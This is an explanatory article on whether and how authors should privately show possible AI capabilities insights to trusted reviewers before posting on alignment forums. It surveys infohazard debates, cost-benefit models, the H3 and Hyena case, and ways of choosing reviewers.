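# Private review of possible AI capabilities insights before posting them on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum

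## What the advice says and where it came from

In private review, an author privately shows an unpublished idea to a few chosen reviewers to help decide whether to post it. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, recommend it for capabilities insights. These are ideas that would help someone build more capable AI systems, whatever the author meant them for.

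Much of the discussion has taken place on LessWrong, a public forum about reasoning and AI, and on the Alignment Forum, which carries more technical work on alignment. Alignment Forum posts also appear on LessWrong. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan (2023) judged that probably no other public venue has a higher share of readers who care about alignment. But some readers don't, and anyone can read the posts, including people whose job is to make AI systems more capable.

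That matters because one finding can serve both purposes. Hobbhahn and Chan used the example of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computations go on inside a neural network. They described three ways such work could lead to stronger systems. A study might directly find a change that makes a network perform better. It might give capabilities researchers an idea for a project of their own. Or it might produce tools that show engineers sooner whether a model has learned what they wanted, so they can try more variants in the same time. The usual name for this unintended help is a capabilities externality.

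In 2023 there was little evidence that interpretability research advanced capabilities. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no attempt to make networks more interpretable that had also made them more capable. But they knew of two capabilities papers that cited the AI company Anthropic's work on "induction heads", a mechanism inside language models, as a core motivation, and the papers' authors had confirmed this. Hobbhahn and Chan worried mostly about the future. They expected that as a tool became more useful for alignment, it would also become more useful for capabilities, so the scarcity of examples might only mean that interpretability was not yet good enough to help with either.

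Writers on these sites often call such ideas "infohazards". The Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, which shares many users with these sites, has an *Information hazard* page that defines the term as a risk from the spread of true information and credits the concept to a 2011 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The word fits a little awkwardly, since a capabilities insight does no harm to the person who learns it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, titled a July 2022 post *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info*. Some later posts listed on LessWrong's *information hazards* page instead have "exfohazard" in their titles, a term for information that is harmless to the person who learns it but harmful if it spreads.

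### Why the question comes before posting

The time to talk to a reviewer is before posting, because an author who waits a month can still post the idea but cannot take it back once it is posted. Hobbhahn and Chan pointed out that readers may have downloaded the text and that web archives keep copies. Even if every copy vanished, someone could remember the method and rebuild it.

They added that most insights change little, for alignment or for capabilities, and a few change a great deal. Their example of a high-impact insight is the paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. So an author who has published five minor results without harm has learned almost nothing about whether publishing a major one would be safe.

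However, irreversibility alone is not enough to justify caution, as a commenter argued under *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research*, a newcomer's post about when to hold work back. The commenter pointed out that almost any internet comment has irreversible consequences, so a person who urges caution also has to argue that the consequences are likely to be large.

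The effects of staying silent can also be hard to reverse. In an EA Forum discussion of hazardous information in general, one commenter gave the example of the programming language C. If someone had persuaded its designers early on to handle lists more securely, programmers would not now be struggling with so much insecure C code. This is a reason not to shelve an idea for years, but a much weaker reason not to wait a few weeks for a reviewer's reply.

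### The advice in writing

An early version, also on the EA Forum, covered all kinds of catastrophic risk and drew many of its examples from biology. Its author wanted discussion of risks to stay public and only dangerous technical details to stay private. The author recommended that a person with a new and possibly hazardous idea first search the internet, because the idea is most likely public already. The person should then privately ask a respected scientist in the field who also knows about catastrophic risks whether the idea is really dangerous. The author also pointed to computer security, where someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker first and publishes later if the maker does not reply.

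Some commenters found this too weak. One who worked on biological risks thought that asking only one scientist first was too lax. Another cited the unilateralist's curse, which arises when several people can each publish the same thing alone. The most optimistic one decides, so it gets published too often. By that reasoning, an author should at least consult several others and see whether they agree, however careful the author's own analysis is. A third commenter said they hadn't had much luck getting people to talk about new ideas at all.

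People in biosecurity give similar advice. When the user "more better" asked on the EA Forum *how to navigate potential infohazards*, a member of the biosecurity team at Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, offered to help and linked to a short contact form. People could fill it in anonymously and were asked to leave out sensitive details. Another respondent agreed that talking to an experienced person is better than writing up the concern, especially in public, but thought the main drawback was that this approach does not scale well.

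LessWrong had a general guide by February 2020, when Michael Aird's *Information hazards* (2020) set out a range of actions open to someone who holds possibly harmful information. On 21 September 2020, in *Needed: AI infohazard policy*, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy asked the field to agree on which results to publish and what to do with the others. Kosoy thought it unreasonable to expect every researcher to solve this alone, since the answer depends on how technical progress behaves as well as on AI itself. Organisations might have internal policies, but as far as Kosoy knew they did not share them. Kosoy's open questions included where an author could go for advice on a particular decision and which narrow circle, if any, should see a dangerous result. Kosoy claimed no good answers and said the aim was to start a debate.

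The nearest thing to answers came from the comments. In the longest one, partly written against a ten-minute timer, the commenter doubted that anyone could draft a full policy in advance, because novel insights are almost by definition unexpected. But it seemed essential to "talk it out with a few senior people first", before relying on personal judgement, again because of the unilateralist's curse. If nobody consults anybody, the person with the laxest standards decides what comes out, whereas having everybody consult senior colleagues would shift that decision to the organisation with the laxest standards. The commenter considered this only an improvement, since organisations would still have to coordinate and would have a motive to be guarded with one another.

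Another commenter, who admitted to "just winging it" with posts of this kind, wanted guidance and resources more than a policy, and said that authors who do not accept a policy will publish elsewhere. Kosoy replied that any policy would have to be voluntary. The most practical proposal of the period also came from this thread. It was for a public page of tools for thinking about AI infohazards, with a list of trusted people who had offered to discuss ideas and give feedback in confidence.

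A disagreement in the thread helps explain why authors look for reviewers inside the alignment field. One commenter thought it unwise for alignment researchers to set these norms without the wider machine learning community. Kosoy replied that the guidelines were for alignment researchers' own work, and that the wider AI community was exactly the group Kosoy wanted to withhold things from.

In July 2022 the alignment company Conjecture published its own rules as *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022). The fullest advice to individual authors came the next year from Hobbhahn and Chan. They recommended "differential publishing": work with high capabilities potential goes at first only to a small number of trusted people and organisations, and work with low potential goes out widely. They ranked the ways of publishing by effort and size of readership, from the narrowest circle to the widest:

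- **Private documents.** The author sends a Google Doc or an unpublished paper to a small group who would benefit from it and whom the author trusts to keep it confidential. People new to the field are usually outside this group. A shared draft, an unpublished LessWrong post that only users whom its author names can open, does the same job.
- **LessWrong or the Alignment Forum.** The readership is public, but an unusually large part of it cares about alignment.
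- **arXiv**, the server where researchers post papers before or without journal publication. Academics rarely count anything less formal as research, however good the blog post.
- **A conference.** This brings the most academic reputation and the most mixed readership.

The order holds only on average. Most forum posts have few readers, but the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda's work on "grokking" (a network's sudden shift from memorising examples to solving the general problem) spread widely among academics after a Twitter thread about it went viral. An author who picks the second circle cannot be sure the work will stay there.

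Hobbhahn and Chan advised authors who are unsure to ask someone more senior, because judging a specific project is hard, especially for a junior person. They told people doing a first project without a mentor not to worry much, because they thought such a project was very unlikely to be able to do a lot of harm. They also noted that some beginners become paralysed by the fear of doing harm. But they said a beginner who is really convinced that there is cause for concern should still consult someone senior.

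Under these two instructions, experienced authors should ask for a review when in doubt, but beginners should ask only if they have a stronger reason. That is sensible if beginners' doubts are mostly unfounded, though beginners are also the least able to tell which doubts are justified. Neither instruction is based on data. Hobbhahn and Chan had talked to many people and published several researchers' widely differing opinions, but they gave no example of a review that had prevented harm.

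### Between secrecy and open publication

The advice has critics on both sides. Tamsin Leake's *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI* (2 May 2024) argued that nearly all ideas about AI should be shared only privately among trusted alignment researchers, and that LessWrong should teach people to reason well instead. Many more people work on building powerful AI than on aligning it, and they have far more money, so in Leake's view most of what alignment researchers publish helps the builders more. Leake argues that this is a reason not to publish even when the effect is small. The post adds that publishing an idea that is already public can still do harm by drawing more attention to it.

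Hobbhahn and Chan advise sharing a risky idea privately first, while Leake thought almost every idea should stay within a private circle. Nearly four years after the proposal for a list of confidential advisers, Leake conceded that no infrastructure for private sharing existed and suggested that authors keep their ideas to themselves. Leake was milder in replies to critics, saying that the purpose had been to make people think about whether to publish, since many post by default. Leake added that some kinds of work, such as decision theory and research on what goals to give an AI, tended to be fine to publish.

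The opposite view is that alignment researchers should publish almost everything. A commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post argued that publishing interpretability results is plainly good for relative progress, because so few people work on interpretability and so many on capabilities. The commenter would hold back a specific result that looked dangerous, as some nuclear physicists once did, but saw no more reason for general caution about interpretability than about physics. An opponent in the thread thought publishing norms might change the speed of capabilities progress by something like 10%. The two negotiated odds for a bet on whether machine learning engineers, if surveyed, would put any interpretability article by Anthropic's Chris Olah among the ten most useful things to read.

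One of Leake's critics made a rough estimate, assuming that at least ten times as many people work on capabilities as on safety and that the two groups are equally able. If every safety researcher switched to capabilities full time, capabilities work would speed up by less than 10%. If they all stopped publishing instead, safety work would slow by 50%, though that figure is only an assumption. The 10% figure depends on safety researchers' ideas not being unusually useful for capabilities. Another commenter disputed this, citing reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method with roots in safety research that helped OpenAI turn a text predictor into a popular product. The critic was not persuaded by this example.

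Even if its assumptions are right, the calculation is an argument against silence as a general rule. It gives little reason not to show one worrying idea to two or three colleagues, since this would keep almost no work from being published. Several of Leake's critics recommended something similar. One suggested that researchers form lasting, high-trust groups, share work and think about externalities within them, and then release the work in stages. Another told authors to get other people's views if they could do so reasonably quickly, then decide for themselves.

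### Since 2024

The clearest example of someone backing away from the advice dates from before 2025. *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* describes how its writer, a newcomer to the field, could not judge the risks of publishing an idea and decided to show it to someone more experienced. The post recommended a quick assessment to help others decide whether to do the same. Nanda replied that people new to the field greatly overestimate the harm they could do, and that the worry makes them more likely to give up. Another commenter added that having to ask someone senior also causes anxiety, and that they would publish fewer blog posts if each one had to go past someone like Olah first. By May 2024 the newcomer had added a note accepting Nanda's criticism, explaining that they had been too new to judge how hazardous research might be, and so determined never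 to advance capabilities that their own progress suffered. They still favoured withholding research that blatantly advances capabilities. This is one person's account, and it supports the instruction about first projects but does not bear on the one about asking when unsure.

Nobody appears to have restated or withdrawn the advice in 2025 or 2026. This is inferred from the absence of any such statement, so a single overlooked comment could disprove it. The closest recent work is *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, a July 2026 paper that proposes graded disclosure for alignment research. The proposal is modeled on the drug industry, where companies keep their manufacturing routes secret but publish trial protocols and side-effect data. Exploratory work would carry light obligations, and claims that inform decisions about deployment or government policy would carry the full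 set. The proposal covers how much evidence researchers release to support a claim, but not whether an author should show an idea to a colleague before posting it.

Authors are therefore still working from instructions that Hobbhahn and Chan wrote in 2023, when they thought interpretability might be too far behind the leading models to help improve them. They warned that this could change.

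## Deciding whether an idea needs private review

Experienced reviewers are few and busy, so an author has to sort most ideas alone before asking anyone. There is no agreed checklist for this. But the same five questions keep coming up when forum users argue about publishing, and an author can attempt all of them without showing the idea to anybody:

1. Is the idea already public?
2. Is it a concrete technique or a vague direction?
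3. Would anyone act on it, coming from this author?
4. Would capabilities researchers find it soon anyway?
5. What would alignment lose if it stayed unpublished?

The first two questions take the least guesswork and are often enough to decide whether an idea needs private review. There seems to be no data on how accurately authors answer any of the questions. The evidence consists of experienced researchers' opinions and a few cases.

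### Is the idea already public?

The best reason to start with a search comes from Beren Millidge, a researcher who worked at Conjecture and became sceptical of most secrecy about AI ideas. In *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (2023), Millidge wrote about often hearing people talk about their supposedly very dangerous ideas. When Millidge later learned what the ideas were, they had already been in the machine learning literature for years. Their results had been mixed, which was why the people who reinvented them had never come across them.

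Millidge thought secrecy caused this mistake. Someone who believes an idea is too dangerous to pursue has little reason to spend days searching the literature, so they never find out that it is old. Even if they search and find nothing, that doesn't prove the idea is new. Researchers can rarely publish failures, so several PhD students may have already tried the idea and given up.

This is one person's account, and Millidge gave no examples. When a reader asked for some under *The problem with infohazards as a concept*, a LessWrong post linking to the essay, someone offered a second-hand story. They understood that people at Conjecture had thought of chain-of-thought prompting (getting a language model to write out its reasoning step by step) and had kept it quiet shortly before papers about it appeared. The story does not quite fit Millidge's account because, if it is true, the idea was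 not yet in the literature and it worked well.

An author who finds that the idea is already public can usually skip the review, because one more post rarely changes how far a known idea spreads. Authors with large followings are the exception, so Leake's warning about drawing attention to public ideas applies mostly to them.

### Is it a technique or a direction?

Capabilities researchers already have more ideas than they can try. One of Leake's critics argued that high-level ideas have little value in themselves, and that the value lies in knowing which ones are correct. Another researcher agreed, pointing out that deep learning's history is full of brilliant insights that turned out to be useless. That researcher would still want an author to reconsider before publishing a better way to initialise a network, or a trick for using chips more efficiently, if the author had tested it in small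 or medium-sized experiments.

Testing an idea can make it more hazardous, because a convincing graph can show people which of thousands of suggestions for faster training to work on. In another thread, a commenter imagined having a way to make neural networks recognise unfamiliar inputs, and asked whether to run a big, flashy demonstration to find out if it worked and then tell no one. A more modest option would be to run a small test and ask a reviewer if the result is good.

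In 2023, Hobbhahn and Chan roughly ranked interpretability results by risk. They considered foundational insights the riskiest, because these can lead to major changes in how engineers design or train networks. Detection methods, such as probing, seemed safer to them. In probing, a researcher trains a small classifier on a network's internal activity to see what information that activity contains. They saw very little risk in more evidence for a known finding, such as another "circuit", a group of components that together do a particular job.

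Millidge would reserve the label "infohazardous" for far fewer ideas. The person applying it should have strong evidence that the idea advances capabilities more than the median paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The idea should also work on real systems at scale, not already be reasonably well known in the field, and have no safety implications. Millidge accepted that someone who stumbles on a way to train models 100 times faster should generally keep it secret.

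The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes replied under *The problem with infohazards as a concept* that the post's original title misrepresented the essay. He read Millidge as accepting that infohazards exist but objecting to people's habit of keeping too much secret. But Byrnes also rejected Millidge's conditions as a general rule, especially the demand for results at scale. He argued that if the most powerful future AI will need a new approach, early work on that approach will look unimpressive, just as the first rockets would have lost to the best aeroplanes. He thought the most hazardous AI work was by obscure theoretical neuroscientists, whose models did nothing very impressive yet.

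Millidge's conditions are reasonable for deciding whether to keep an idea secret permanently, but too strict for deciding whether to ask a colleague about it, since hardly any independent author can test an idea at scale.

### Would anyone act on it?

Some alignment researchers rely on the "nobody cares" model, which holds that by default hardly anyone reads a piece of research, and fewer still try to use it. Turning a theory into something that works can take months, and most theories fail along the way, so practitioners sensibly ignore them until they see evidence that the hard part is over. A flashy demonstration provides that evidence, and a strong reputation can make people pay attention even without it. An unknown author who posts theory without a demonstration therefore already has a good deal of privacy.

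Byrnes similarly argued that if a random person announces what the next big shift in AI will be, that is probably not an infohazard even if they are right, because people make such claims all the time and nobody listens. The same claim might be an infohazard if it came from a leader of the field in a keynote speech, from someone who controls research funding, or with code that anyone can run. Two authors with the same idea can therefore have good reasons to make different decisions about private review.

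The protection may not last, though, because people may go back through an author's old posts if the author later becomes well known. Byrnes raised a more immediate problem. The people to worry about are a few pioneers already looking for the next big idea, rather than typical practitioners. Byrnes compared them to an engineer trying to build the first rocket while everyone else follows the news about faster trains. The engineer needs better heat-resistant tiles and will read even the most obscure papers about them. The researcher who had set out the "nobody cares" model was persuaded, and realised that their own theoretical work was the sort of thing such a pioneer would look for.

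Another objection in that discussion was that the model is self-defeating, because work that nobody notices cannot help alignment either. The reply was that people who understand the alignment problem know what to search for. That may be true, but Byrnes's pioneers also find things by knowing what to search for.

### Would others find it soon anyway?

Byrnes suggested asking whether capabilities researchers will work the idea out and publish it before AI becomes powerful enough to transform the world. If they will, it might make sense to keep the idea private and work on something else until they do. If the idea turns out to be wrong, little is lost by waiting.

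Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who did early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the same premise. He thought that others would increasingly have developed the method anyway, so safety researchers had done little to speed up AI by developing it. Both arguments can be right. When other people are close behind, publishing does little harm, but waiting for them also loses little. The fact that someone else will find an idea is therefore not enough reason to publish it. The decision depends on what alignment researchers could do with the idea in the meantime.

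It is also very hard to guess how long others would take. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a 2023 post from Conjecture, gives chain-of-thought prompting as an example of a useful delay. According to the post, the trick took a few years to spread beyond a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text game that runs on language models, and this drastically slowed progress. Christiano replied that the method took off when models became smart enough to benefit from it, that people inside the labs had often discussed it, and that the delay had made almost no difference. Informed people disagree about this even in hindsight, so an author's forecast for a new idea deserves little confidence.

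One useful clue is whether anyone else is working on the same problem. Commenters under *The problem with infohazards as a concept* compared two discoveries made at Bell Labs. The inventors of the transistor worried that outsiders, such as a semiconductor laboratory at Purdue University, would beat them to the patent. Claude Shannon seemed to have no such rivals for the central results of information theory, because hardly anyone else had seen the problem. Others in the thread doubted that Shannon had made much practical difference, because digital computers were just arriving and they thought engineers would soon have invented error-correcting codes without the theory. The comparison still suggests that an author who can name three groups working on a problem should expect one of them to solve it. An idea that poses a new problem could make a much larger difference compared with what would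 have happened without it.

The writers at Conjecture also argued that small accelerations compound into large ones. A commenter replied that they don't if capabilities grow exponentially. If capabilities grow at a rate *k* and an idea multiplies them once by a factor *m*, every later milestone arrives earlier by (ln *m*)/*k*, which is how long the rest of the field would have needed to make the same gain. An idea that doubles capabilities therefore brings every later milestone forward by one doubling time, however early the idea comes. An early push might matter more under other patterns of growth, and nobody in the discussion knew which pattern was right.

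Christiano thought that slower progress later would partly offset any acceleration now. For example, making AI look a year more advanced now might bring the dangerous period forward by only half a year, since chips, investment and training people all take time. If a year close to that period is worth twice as much for safety as a year now, the half year regained later makes up for the year lost now. Christiano still thought faster progress in 2023 was probably harmful on balance, but less harmful than a simple count of lost months would imply.

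### What would alignment lose?

Millidge thought the main drawback of secrecy was the loss of feedback. A critical outsider may see at once why an idea fails, or know that someone tried it years ago. A good idea also does nothing for alignment if too few people know about it to build on it. Progress in most sciences comes from many people, and nobody can tell beforehand who will make the next useful contribution.

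However, an author can easily overestimate this loss. Hobbhahn and Chan thought that most of the direct benefit of an alignment project comes from a fairly small community working on similar topics. The other benefits are vaguer, like attracting people to the field, or personal, like citations and job offers. The personal benefits matter a great deal to someone without a job in the field, but losing them is not a loss to alignment. If twenty people could use a result, sending it to them preserves most of its value.

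Nanda suggested a quicker test for interpretability work, which is whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher without improving anyone's understanding of models. A commenter under *The problem with infohazards as a concept* preferred to ask whether keeping the idea quiet would delay capabilities by more months than it would delay alignment.

### The A × B × C model

Christiano turned this comparison into a simple calculation in a comment under *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*. It has three parts:

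- **A** is the number of researchers working on existential safety as a share of all AI researchers. Christiano guessed 1% or 10%, depending on how broadly one defines safety work.
- **B** is how much these researchers speed up capabilities if they ignore the side effects of their projects, compared with how much they would if they worked on capabilities directly. Christiano guessed 10%.
- **C** is how many times worse a month of capabilities progress is than a month of safety progress is good. Christiano guessed 10, and expected the number to rise as the rest of the world did more to prepare for AI.

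In one month, the safety field produces a month of safety progress. If its members all worked on capabilities instead, they would add roughly A months of capabilities progress. As a by-product of safety work they add only B times that, and each month of it does C times as much harm as a month of safety progress does good. The harm as a share of the benefit is therefore:

- with A at 1%: 0.01 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.01, or 1%
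- with A at 10%: 0.1 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.1, or 10%

Christiano's own estimate was nearer 1%, partly because Christiano thought capabilities research made up less than 30% of what brings powerful AI closer, with the rest coming from things like better chips and experience with products.

The disagreement is mostly about B. Christiano's impression was that many people in AI safety would put it at about 100%, and at ten times the direct effect for good alignment work. This changes the result a great deal:

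| B | Harm as a share of benefit, A = 1% | Harm as a share of benefit, A = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 10% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 1,000% |

Christiano thought capabilities externalities would be worth thinking about if B were 1, and a major consideration in choosing a project if B were 10.

Christiano intended the model for choosing projects across a whole field. *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* adapts it to a single post by asking, for example, how many people would use the contents for alignment and how many for capabilities. It recommends this quick assessment, though its writer admits that hard numbers are essentially impossible to find. Nanda replied that the model seemed to involve "ridiculously hard questions" about indirect effects, which Nanda struggled to answer even for their own work.

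A low average is also weak evidence about any particular idea. Suppose that safety researchers publish 100 results, each worth one unit to alignment. If A is 10% and B is 0.1, the total harm is 10 units, so publishing everything leaves a net benefit of 90. But suppose that one foundational idea does all the harm and the other 99 results do nothing for capabilities. That idea does 10 units of harm and one unit of good, so its own B is 10, even though the average is still 0.1. Holding it back would raise the net benefit from 90 to 99.

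The example favors caution because it assumes that the foundational idea is no more useful to alignment than the others. Hobbhahn and Chan gave superposition, in which networks seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons, as a case where both effects could be large. A breakthrough in understanding it could make models much easier to inspect and also much cheaper to run. An author cannot use the model to decide whether to publish something like that.

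### The test case: H3 and Hyena

In another exchange about the same estimate, one of Christiano's critics expected interpretability researchers to inspire better network designs, and linked to a new paper on H3. H3 remains the best-documented case of interpretability work contributing to capabilities research. Chan recalled that worry on Twitter about H3 was one reason for writing the 2023 post with Hobbhahn.

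Transformers use attention, which compares each token (a word or part of a word) with the others in the text. The computation this takes grows with the square of the text's length. A state-space model instead carries forward a running summary, which takes less computation on long texts, but in 2022 such models were clearly worse at language. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) investigated what they were missing.

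Fu and colleagues based their diagnosis on Anthropic's work on induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier appearance of the current token and copies what came after it. Anthropic's researchers had argued that this kind of skill explains most of a transformer's ability to learn from its prompt. Fu and colleagues used two small tests of it. In the first, a special marker appears among random tokens, and when it reappears at the end, the model must give the token that followed it before. The second, associative recall, gives the model several pairs and asks for the partner of one item. Existing state-space models did badly, so the team designed the H3 layer to remember what followed a particular event and to compare tokens across a text.

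| Model | Induction test (%) | Associative recall (%) | Perplexity on web text (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (older state-space model) | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces (older state-space model) | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 |

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. H3 cut the perplexity gap to the transformer from 3.4 points to 0.4, so the tests helped. But they were an imperfect guide, since Gated State Spaces did worse than S4D on both tests and still predicted text better. The new layer also drew largely on earlier work. Its multiplication step, which compares tokens, came from linear attention, a variant of ordinary attention that needs less computation. Fu and colleagues built the rest on earlier state-space models.

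A hybrid of H3 with two attention layers attracted the most notice. Its perplexity of 19.6 beat the transformer's, but Gated State Spaces with two attention layers reached 19.8, so most of the hybrid's advantage did not depend on the H3 layer, which induction heads had inspired. The team trained hybrids of up to 2.7 billion parameters, small compared with the leading models of the time.

*Hyena Hierarchy* (February 2023) built on H3 and drew on the same induction-heads work. *Mamba* (December 2023) used the induction test again, this time on texts of up to about a million tokens. H3 and Hyena performed about equally on that test, contrary to what the Hyena team had found. In a related copying test, a model with H3's overall structure scored 57.0% with an older inner layer and 99.7% with Mamba's new one. The induction test, which came from interpretability research, was still in use after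 the design it first inspired had been superseded.

Researchers were still studying Mamba in February 2026. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that Mamba needs longer contexts than a transformer before induction appears.

Chan thought no real capabilities advance had come from cases like H3, and in particular none that persisted as models grew. Chan was judging H3 and earlier examples, not Mamba. Even people who admired the Anthropic work disagreed about whether it should have been public. One commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post called the work great but thought publishing it had probably been quite harmful, because it inspired work like Hyena. Nanda thought the benefit could be huge if it drew many researchers into useful interpretability work.

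### Rare hits

H3 is good evidence for the view that authors worry too much. Leake's critics had argued that ideas which help capabilities a lot are hard to find, and that it is hard to convince anyone of them without a reputation for being right. In this case, the finding came from a famous group and a strong team built on it, but it still had little or no effect on leading models. An unknown author's post would presumably have less effect.

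Chan did not think H3 should change anyone's mind much in either direction, because so few advances last that each failure is very weak evidence about the next case. The harm would come from a very unusual idea, which the critics' argument about typical ideas doesn't cover.

People have strong incentives to improve models and are good at finding reasons why their own project is worth it. One of Christiano's opponents therefore wanted researchers to follow a working rule of helping capabilities as little as possible, even though the true goal is a good balance between safety and capabilities. The same bias could affect an author who is keen to post. A reviewer who gains nothing from the post can help check that bias, which is perhaps the best argument for asking someone even when the author's own answers look reassuring.

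### What a forum idea could add in late 2026

Most of these arguments date from 2022 to 2024. By late 2026, the leading labs have models stronger than any they have released, and AI does much of their research. Nobody seems to have measured how this changes the effect of a forum post, so any answer is an inference.

An author can now learn less from a literature search. In 2024, one of Leake's critics already found it hard to see where the frontier was because so much was secret. A lab that can set AI agents to try thousands of changes to a training method has probably tested many of the tricks an outsider might think of, without publishing the results. A post about such a trick would add little to that lab's knowledge, but it could still help less advanced developers who cannot see those results.

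Obscurity also protects an idea less than it used to. The "nobody cares" model depends on people having too little time to read most research and too little patience to make it work. One commenter on that model pointed out that an AI system has time to read everything an author writes. Agents that can also write and run the experiments remove much of the need for patience. An unknown author without a demonstration can no longer count on months passing before someone tries the idea.

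The ideas most likely to add to a lab's capabilities work are ones its agents aren't already looking for, such as a new question or an explanation of why networks behave as they do. The work on induction heads offered such an explanation, and it gave other researchers something specific to test even though it didn't describe how to build a better model. An author with a similar explanation should ask for a review even if it looks purely theoretical, because a lab could start testing its practical uses the day it is posted.

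## Choosing reviewers and sending them the idea

A reviewer has to know what AI developers are already doing, keep the idea private, and have time to read it. A reviewer who lacks this knowledge may mistake an old idea for a dangerous new one, or dismiss a dangerous one as trivial. An indiscreet reviewer may leak the idea, and a busy one may never reply.

Few people have all three qualities. People learn current practice best by working at or near a company that builds AI, but those who do are usually busy, and many owe a duty to an employer that could use the idea. Authors also hesitate to bother the people they trust most. One forum user would have trusted Yudkowsky with every post they had written, but didn't feel able to message him about each new one. They sent their riskier posts only to people they both trusted and felt free to contact, a group they described as very small.

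Nobody seems to have compared how well different kinds of reviewers judge ideas. The case for each kind is based on forum advice, what organisations offer, and inference from what the reviewer is likely to know and who they work for.

### Whom to ask

A friend who is closer to AI research than the author is often the easiest person to reach. One LessWrong user had an idea for making current AI systems interact with the world in a more humanlike way, but couldn't tell whether it was a capabilities insight or nothing. They asked readers whether to post it, tell such a friend, email a research institute, ask the AI model Claude, spend a week or more testing it, or forget about it. One commenter recommended telling the friend, if the user was reasonably confident that the friend would put a dangerous idea out of their mind. But the commenter warned that the friend might help less than expected,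 because no one person knows the whole field and it is surprisingly hard to explain an idea to someone with a different background.

Asking a friend whether an idea is already known is therefore more useful when the answer is yes. If the friend can name the paper, that settles the question, but an idea that one friend hasn't heard of may still be known to others.

The same reply suggested posting the question publicly without the idea and waiting to see if any trustworthy AI scientists got in touch. This finds people who have time, which is otherwise hard for an author to judge. But it may also attract people who want a capabilities insight for themselves, so the author still has to find out who the volunteers are.

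The usual recommendation is to ask senior alignment researchers, and Conjecture considered several well-known ones as outside reviewers for its own projects. They are more likely than a friend to see both how an idea could advance capabilities and what alignment would lose without it. Getting their attention is difficult, though two people in biosecurity have tried to reassure authors about this. One expected that experts would much rather hear a mistaken worry than see a real hazard spread because its finder was too nervous to write. The other thought that even an expert too busy for a call would know a suitable junior person to pass the question to. Alignment researchers may feel the same way, but both people were describing biosecurity. A referral may also expose the idea to one more person.

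A public list of willing reviewers would help newcomers most, since they don't know whom to approach. But when forum users discussed this kind of infrastructure, one worried about the social effects of an explicit, community-wide list of trusted people. Anyone left off the list might reasonably take offence.

Some forum answers suggest sending the idea to a funder. One respondent pointed out that effective altruism has no central decision-maker and thought Open Philanthropy might come closest, because it is generally trusted and has experience with these questions. Its biosecurity staff offered help in response to more better's question, but the offer was about biosecurity. An author with an idea about training language models would need to find someone who works on AI. Authors who hope for a grant may also be reluctant to show a funder a worry that could turn out to be silly.

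An author could also contact the Effective Altruism community health team about some problems. *Contact people for the EA community* (Wise, Low and Darnell) explains that the team helps people who have had uncomfortable experiences in the community or need advice about a difficult interpersonal problem. It suggests that anyone who knows only the team's older policies read the new confidentiality policy before sharing sensitive information. The team could help an author whose collaborator is threatening to publish without agreement, but it is not an obvious place to find out whether a training method is new.

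The LessWrong team has also offered to read work before publication. In *You can get feedback on ideas and external drafts too*, it invited authors to use the site's support chat or email to send an idea with no draft, or a document written elsewhere. The team offered feedback and proofreading, so an author who wants an opinion about hazards should ask for one explicitly and ask who will see the message.

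### Asking people inside AI labs

One commenter had talked to people at DeepMind, OpenAI and universities, and came away very sure that many ideas for increasing capabilities were already circulating. The commenter tentatively suggested that authors check their ideas with someone in those circles and share whatever that person considers unoriginal.

Asking a lab employee which ideas they already know is a good way to decide what to post but a poor way to keep new ideas from the labs. Suppose an author shows an employee ten ideas and the employee recognises eight. The author publishes those eight, which are of little use to the lab, and withholds the other two, which are the only ones worth protecting. But the employee has already seen those two and works at a company that could use them.

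The employee's answers can also reveal information. An employee who says that an unpublished idea is unoriginal may reveal that the lab has already tried it, so a careful employee will refuse to answer or be vague. If readers know that the author posts only ideas that insiders recognise, they can treat every post as a hint about what some lab is doing. Posting an idea that one lab already knows may also give it to competitors that don't.

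A lab's safety staff are a better choice than its capabilities researchers because they are more likely to share the author's worry. They are also among the few people outside the author's circle who can tell whether labs have already gone further than the idea in unpublished work. But they work for the same lab as the capabilities researchers, and the author usually doesn't know what the lab requires them to report. One compromise is to ask them only about the general area, such as whether labs already work on choosing the order of training data, and to show the method itself to a reviewer who works elsewhere.

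### Asking an AI model first

A model can compare an idea with a large literature in minutes, so it is useful for checking whether the idea is already public. LessWrong now provides instructions for AI agents that help authors with their drafts. The default review checks for existing research that the post should mention, as well as for weak arguments, missed considerations, misrepresented sources and unclear writing. It doesn't check whether publishing the post could do harm. An author can also ask a model about possible harm, but there seems to be no evidence on how well models answer.

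The most capable models also belong to companies that could use a capabilities insight. In September 2026, people publicly disputed whether one of these companies had learned something from a user's prompts.

On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on closely related equations with Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, as a personal project. They had used several AI models and put all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, Buckmaster asked OpenAI employees whether their model had trained on those sessions or had access to them. They replied that the model did not look up user data. Buckmaster asked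 again about training and got no answer. He said he did not know whether OpenAI had used the data and was not accusing anyone.

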